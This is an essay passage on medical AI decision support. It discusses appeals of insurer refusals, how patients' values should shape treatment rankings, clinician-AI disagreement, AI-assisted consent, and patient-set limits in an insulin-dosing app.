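The figures show that an insurer can lose most of its appeals while nearly nine out of ten of its refusals go unchallenged, but they can't show how many refusals were wrong. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, since the doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it with the appeal. Some patients also get treatment without appealing, because their doctor sends a new request or chooses something else the plan covers.

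### People who don't ask

The people least able to ask for a review are often those who need it most. Someone recovering from a stroke may not manage the paperwork, and a patient without a regular doctor has nobody to write the supporting letter. A dismissed worker may need a reference from the employer he would have to challenge. California forbids retaliation against workers who use their rights under the new law, but some will still fear it. *Consent All the Way Down* adds that few Californians use their rights under the state's consumer privacy law, years after it took effect.

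Some wrong decisions give people no reason to object. If software wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she won't ask for a second opinion until she has symptoms. A parent whose risk score is wrongly low won't ask for a review either, and the child at risk can't. Review on request is therefore best suited to adverse decisions that the affected people can recognise and that mainly harm them. It is badly suited to missed diagnoses and to decisions that endanger someone else.

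Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. The directive lets workers' representatives request a review on their behalf, where national law or practice allows it. A union that handles 50 deactivations may notice a pattern that no single courier could see. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its refusal of care on appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient has to object only once.

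An insurer could also have independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If the doctors would have approved only 1% of those requests, the insurer could reasonably keep reviewing refusals only when patients ask. If they would have approved 30%, it would have good reason to review refusals without waiting for patients to ask.

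## The affected person's values in the decision

A doctor who reviews a refusal usually asks whether it was correct. But many medical decisions have no answer that is correct for everyone, because a treatment that lengthens life can also make it more unpleasant. Someone has to decide how much discomfort the extra time is worth. A program that ranks treatments contains an answer, usually one its developers chose.

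*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a treatment that can make the fingers or limbs swell. A pianist, a professional runner and a teacher would almost certainly see that risk differently. A program could calculate the risk exactly and still recommend the wrong treatment to one of them.

### One forecast, two right answers

Suppose cancer patients can choose between two treatments. The figures are illustrative and don't describe real drugs.

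| | Intensive treatment | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 36 months | 28 months |
| Months with severe fatigue and numb hands | 18 | 4 |
| Months without them | 18 | 24 |

A program that ranks treatments by survival recommends the intensive one to everybody. Let q be the value a patient puts on a month with side effects, compared with a month without them. If q is 1, she doesn't mind the side effects, and if q is 0, a month with them is worth nothing to her. The intensive treatment is worth 18 + 18q good months and the mild one 24 + 4q. They are equally good when q is 3/7, about 0.43.

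| Patient | q | Intensive treatment | Mild treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retired teacher who wants as much time as possible with her grandchildren | 0.8 | 32.4 good months | 27.2 good months | Intensive |
| A pianist who lives for playing | 0.2 | 21.6 good months | 24.8 good months | Mild |

The program's forecasts are right for both patients, but following its recommendation would leave the pianist worse off by the equivalent of 3.2 good months. More data about cancer wouldn't help, because the program lacks a fact about the pianist.

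A single number is a simplification. People often don't know beforehand how they would cope with numb hands, and some get used to it. A patient who wants to be at her daughter's wedding in two years also cares about her chance of living that long, which she can't learn from an average survival time.

### Software that takes patients' values as an input

Rosalind McDougall made the best-known argument about this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which took details from a patient's record, searched more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks, and ranked the possible treatments. It marked recommended treatments in green, those worth considering in amber and the rest in red. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre had trained it, and IBM could adapt it to a country's guidelines and available drugs, but its ranking prioritised living longer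 for every patient.

McDougall objected that the values behind the ranking were not the patient's own. One person with a terminal illness may want only relief from symptoms, while another wants more chemotherapy. McDougall also objected that the system did nothing to show that the ranking depended on values, so doctors and patients might think the computer had worked out the right answer.

The doctor and patient can still discuss the list, but McDougall thinks this is too late because the patient's values should determine the ranking. In the example, the pianist would have to argue for a treatment that the screen marks in amber.

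She wants "value-flexible" software, which takes the patient's own goals as an input. It could ask the pianist questions that reveal her q and rank the treatments accordingly. *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model* (Liu and Xiao, 2023) proposes a system that sorts patients' values into detailed categories and searches published research for evidence on how each should affect the choice of therapy. The system can work only where such research exists, and Liu and Xiao report that very few clinical guidelines are based on values.

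Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, revisit the debate that followed McDougall's article. One objection to her view is that such software only gives evidence-based advice and people still make the decision. This works well as a defence of a program that forecasts 36 months with one treatment and 28 with the other, but less well for one that ranks the treatments, because nobody can say which is better for a patient without some value for q. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving out the ranking, but would still be choosing which outcomes to forecast.

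Designers of value-flexible software also decide which values a patient can enter. If "being able to play" isn't on the list, the pianist may have to settle for "quality of life". *Designing a mHealth clinical decision support system for Parkinson's disease* recommends considering patients' values earlier, by choosing which symptoms the system evaluates based on how important they are to patients. If the system never collects data on finger movement, it can't be adjusted later to account for the pianist's priority.

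### The reviewer's own values

A doctor can override the recommendation and give the pianist the mild treatment. But she might also give it to the teacher, because she herself would hate having numb hands. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have the teacher's priorities and 40 have the pianist's. The program always recommends the intensive treatment, which suits 60 patients, while a doctor who always overrides it chooses a treatment that suits only 40. A doctor who asks her patients about their priorities and follows them could suit all 100, and would override the program 40 times.

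Both doctors have the same authority to override, so both would satisfy a law that requires only this authority. If review is to protect patients' values, the reviewer also needs to know what the patient wants.

Some patients worry that doctors will overlook what they want. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a survey, concerns about patient-centred care and autonomy came up more often in answers about doctors (11%) than in answers about AI (6%). One participant complained that doctors "don't know what I need or want for my body". The comparison doesn't show that software respects preferences better, since most people have had far more contact with doctors and so more chances to be ignored by them. McDougall also cites research that found that few healthcare providers consistently try to involve patients, and even fewer adjust care to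 what patients prefer.

### Patients as "fellow workers"

Salloch and Eriksen, in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, propose that patients and clinicians should reason together about what a program's output means and how to use it. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, who compared reason to agreement among free citizens. On this view, reasoning with people means making claims they can question and accepting their claims when they are valid. A doctor who says only that the computer recommends a treatment is relying on authority. People become what Kant called "fellow workers" when they try to see the point of what the others contribute.

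Each party has something to do:

- The patient asks questions, checks whether she has understood, and says what she knows about her body and her life.
- The clinician explains why she relies on the output or departs from it, and treats the patient's account as evidence.
- Both tell the software's designers what helps and what doesn't.
- The hospital gives patients or their representatives a say in whether and how to use such systems.

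This requires more of both sides than ordinary shared decision-making, in which the doctor mainly supplies the medical facts and the patient supplies preferences. Salloch and Eriksen mention programs that predict whether someone will misuse opioids. If a patient in severe pain gets a high score, what she says about her pain and her use of medicines is a reason to think the score may be wrong, as well as an expression of her preferences.

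Salloch and Eriksen also hope that patients' questions will reduce automation bias. Warning doctors about the bias and making them more accountable have both had little success. They cite research in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to give reasons but didn't know what kind. A patient's questions are unpredictable in this way. But answering them is still a form of accountability, which Salloch and Eriksen admit has done little so far, and they offer no trial in which patients' questions helped doctors catch a program's errors.

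The most obvious objection is that doctors don't have time. Ten extra minutes with each of 20 patients comes to more than three hours a day. Salloch and Eriksen reply that clinics can adapt the ideal to other needs such as efficiency. For example, a clinic could reserve long conversations for choices that depend heavily on the patient's priorities, like the one between the two cancer treatments.

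Patients also lack medical expertise, but they don't need it to ask a useful question. Salloch and Eriksen quote a clinician who, while testing a decision aid, doubted that patients could grasp uncertainty. They point out that one could find out by talking to patients. A bigger difficulty is that the doctor may not know the answers, because the software doesn't show her enough information. But patients don't always need a technical explanation. It may help them to learn that designers adjusted a program to avoid missing cancers, and from this they also learn about a value built into it.

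Illness is harder to address, since someone with a high fever can't reason about treatment for long. Salloch and Eriksen accept that joint reasoning must take different forms for different patients, and deliberately leave the details open. This makes the proposal more realistic but also easier to evade, because a hospital can nearly always say it did enough if less is required whenever a ward is busy or a patient is ill.

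They also insist that taking part doesn't make patients liable for the result. A hospital that wants this to be true in practice should say so in its consent forms.

### When the doctor and the software disagree

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 75-year-old arrives at hospital short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so blood thinners are risky. A program recommends a full dose of them. The doctor, Parker, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which is better.

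Pozzi and colleagues criticise three common ways to handle such a disagreement. If Parker defers to the program, she disregards what she has learned from seeing and talking to the patient. If she simply overrules it, she loses whatever she could have learned from its data. Getting a second doctor's opinion may take too long for a patient with a clot, and that doctor may suggest yet another treatment. Even two philosophers who favour deference concede that a doctor who follows a superior system will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

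Pozzi and colleagues think doctors should first work out what the disagreement is about. The program may have different evidence, because it has analysed the scan but has no information about how the patient looks and feels. Or Parker and the program may have the same evidence but weigh the earlier bleeding differently. Their recommendations may also reflect different values. Both are cautious, but the program's guards against the clot and Parker's guards against a bleed. Parker might give a short course of blood thinners, which Pozzi and colleagues regard as a productive use of the disagreement.

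The patient's view enters this case only through the doctor, Parker. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding, which makes Parker more careful. That works if the patient mentions the fear and Parker takes it seriously. If Parker and the program had both recommended the full dose, nothing would have prompted Parker to ask. Pozzi and colleagues warn that a doctor and a program can agree and both be wrong about the facts. The two can also agree on a treatment the patient doesn't want.

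The short course is also a compromise between the program's answer and the doctor's, and the patient may not want it. Someone who dreads bleeding may prefer monitoring even after hearing how dangerous an untreated clot can be. Doctors are usually the right people to settle a disagreement about evidence, but the patient should decide which risk to run when the risk is their own. To make that decision, the patient needs to hear that there are two reasonable options, regardless of which one the software recommended.

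### Asking first and recording who decided

Hospitals and developers can build this into the order in which things happen. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose a consent process with four phases:

1. The patient and physician discuss the patient's goals and, broadly, their values.
2. The patient talks to a medically tested language model at home, for as long as they like, about the options and how these fit their values.
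3. The model writes a report on the patient's questions, concerns and apparent misunderstandings.
4. The physician reads the report, discusses what is still unclear, and confirms consent.

The patient states some priorities before any software offers an opinion. The second phase also helps people who keep quiet because they don't want to waste a doctor's time. Allen and colleagues note that nobody buys a house after one conversation with an estate agent, and argue that depending on others for help is part of making one's own decision. The main danger is that the model steers the patient while appearing to help, and the physician may not notice this when reading the model's report.

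Asking the pianist first what matters to her may not be enough. In the heart-sound experiment, some physicians recorded the right answer and then changed it when the AI disagreed. The pianist might likewise say that playing matters most to her and then choose the treatment marked in green. She may have learned something that changed her mind, or she may have lost confidence in her own judgment. The software can make that loss of confidence less likely by leaving out the colours and showing what she would gain and lose with each option, such as eight more months of life but 14 more months of numb hands.

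The record should then state whose values the decision was based on: the patient's, a relative's, the doctor's or the software's default. If 90 of 100 records name the default, the hospital knows that hardly anyone is asking patients. But a badly designed form will produce false records. In *Barriers and facilitators to the adoption of electronic clinical decision support systems*, British family doctors complained about software that made them pick an action from a fixed list before they could dismiss an alert. They could either record something untrue or leave a record that might make them look culpable. The form therefore needs an option such as "not discussed" and space to give a reason.

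Before relying on a system, a hospital can also examine whose choices it restricts. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) did this for Dora, software that phones British patients after cataract surgery and in other routine situations. They listed its benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy for each group, and unexpectedly found risks to clinicians' autonomy as well as patients'. Only the research team, which included staff of Dora's developer, took part in the early workshops, so patients had not yet identified constraints themselves.

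### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

Patients could also set limits within which software may act without asking them again. UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, already works within limits, but the clinician sets them. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the healthcare provider specifies the treatment plan. The last column of the table shows what a patient could reasonably control instead.

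| Setting | Who sets it in UpDoc | What the patient could set |
|---|---|---|
| Type of insulin | Clinician | A choice among the medically suitable types |
| Blood sugar target | Clinician | A range within the clinician's outer limits |
| Maximum dose | Clinician | A lower maximum, within safe limits |
| How the dose changes | Clinician | Smaller steps |
| Response to low or high blood sugar | Clinician | Whom to contact, but not whether to respond |

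Suppose the truck driver uses the app and his doctor sets a morning target of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. He would prefer 110 to 150 on long trips, because low blood sugar could make him faint at the wheel. Higher blood sugar can damage his eyes and kidneys over the years, but that harm falls mainly on him, so a doctor who has explained it could let him choose. If he wanted a target so low that he risked fainting, she should refuse, because he could injure other people on the road.

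UpDoc only gives instructions, so the driver could inject less insulin than instructed without telling anyone. The FDA has also cleared software that controls an insulin pump directly, which makes this harder. Secretly injecting less is a poor substitute for setting a limit, because his doctor will see a patient who doesn't follow instructions and may never learn that he is afraid of fainting.

Defaults matter too, because busy clinicians may leave them unchanged. The FDA has already authorised a plan that lets the company change UpDoc's default blood sugar goal and the highest dose a clinician can set. The company must test these changes and notify users. Patients may not realise that a new default makes a different trade-off between high and low blood sugar.

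HLTH (2026) reports that a Stanford trial supported UpDoc's clearance, but the FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software tests, usability studies and similarity to an earlier device. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the Stanford trial, which randomly assigned 32 adults to a voice program or usual care for eight weeks. A clinician chose each patient's blood sugar goal and rules for changing the dose, and the program only followed those rules.

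Patients with the program took a median of 15 days to reach the optimal dose, while fewer than half of the other patients reached it within eight weeks. They took 83% of their insulin as instructed, compared with 50%. Their distress about diabetes fell slightly, while the other group's rose. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. These are good results for a small trial, but "optimal" meant that the dose met the clinician's goal. The trial didn't measure whether that goal suited the patient, and someone who took less insulin because he feared fainting would have counted as not following the plan.

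Larger reviews have the same gap. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers seven randomised trials. It assesses blood sugar, safety, adherence and acceptance, but not whether treatment matched patients' values. In one trial in Chinese hospitals, doctors adopted 98.9% of a program's recommendations, so patients' wishes could have changed at most about one in 90 of its doses. A non-exhaustive search found no trials in which patients stated their preferences first or set the software's limits.

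### Patients who can't decide for themselves

An unconscious patient can't set a limit, and someone with advanced dementia may not understand one. But capacity depends on the decision. A woman who can't compare survival figures may still be able to say that needles terrify her, and her doctor should take this into account. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* includes impaired sight among the limitations designers should address. A patient who can't read the screen needs one he can use, so that he can make the decision himself.

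When a patient can't decide, others have to work out what he would have wanted. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales requires them to consider his wishes, feelings, beliefs and values as far as they can find these out. Relatives often know most about this, but they may have interests of their own. A daughter who provides all her father's care at night might favour a treatment that makes him sleep. The record should therefore distinguish what he once said from what she thinks best.

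Software could instead predict the patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Suppose it would be right in 75 of 100 cases and relatives in 70. That is a reason for relatives to consult it, but not clearly a reason to replace them, since many people would want their family to decide even if the family made a few more mistakes. The software also has the problem McDougall found in Watson, because it attributes other people's values to the patient. If he wrote down his wishes while he still could, or named someone to decide, that should count for more than a prediction.

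### The duty-of-care objection

Tamar Tavory and her co-author Pelled think the problem extends beyond patients who legally lack capacity. In Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*, they argue that most regulation assumes an independent person who holds rights, and gives patients notice, privacy, transparency, a human somewhere in the process and a remedy after harm. They consider these safeguards necessary but insufficient, because patients are often anxious, confused or overwhelmed and depend on other people's judgment. In *Regulating AI in Mental Health* (2024), Tavory had already criticised the dominant approach to AI ethics for overlooking the technology's effect on human relationships.

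Their objection also applies to the designs above. A program that asks patients about their values, explains the options and records the answers could shift work from clinicians to patients and give the hospital a document to use against them. Tavory and Pelled want AI-supported consent to produce "substantive autonomy, not merely better documentation". They would also ask whether a system makes patients less vulnerable, whether it keeps a responsible person available, and whether a worried patient can reach that person.

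A duty to care can become an excuse for paternalism if the hospital alone decides what caring for someone involves. A court can also judge more easily whether a patient received a notice than whether software made him less vulnerable. But parts of the duty are easy to check, such as how long patients wait for a person after they ask for help. Patients can also make some choices before they need care. A man whose blood sugar drops at three in the morning is in no state to decide whom to call, but his clinic can ask him when he starts using the app whether to call a nurse, his wife or both.
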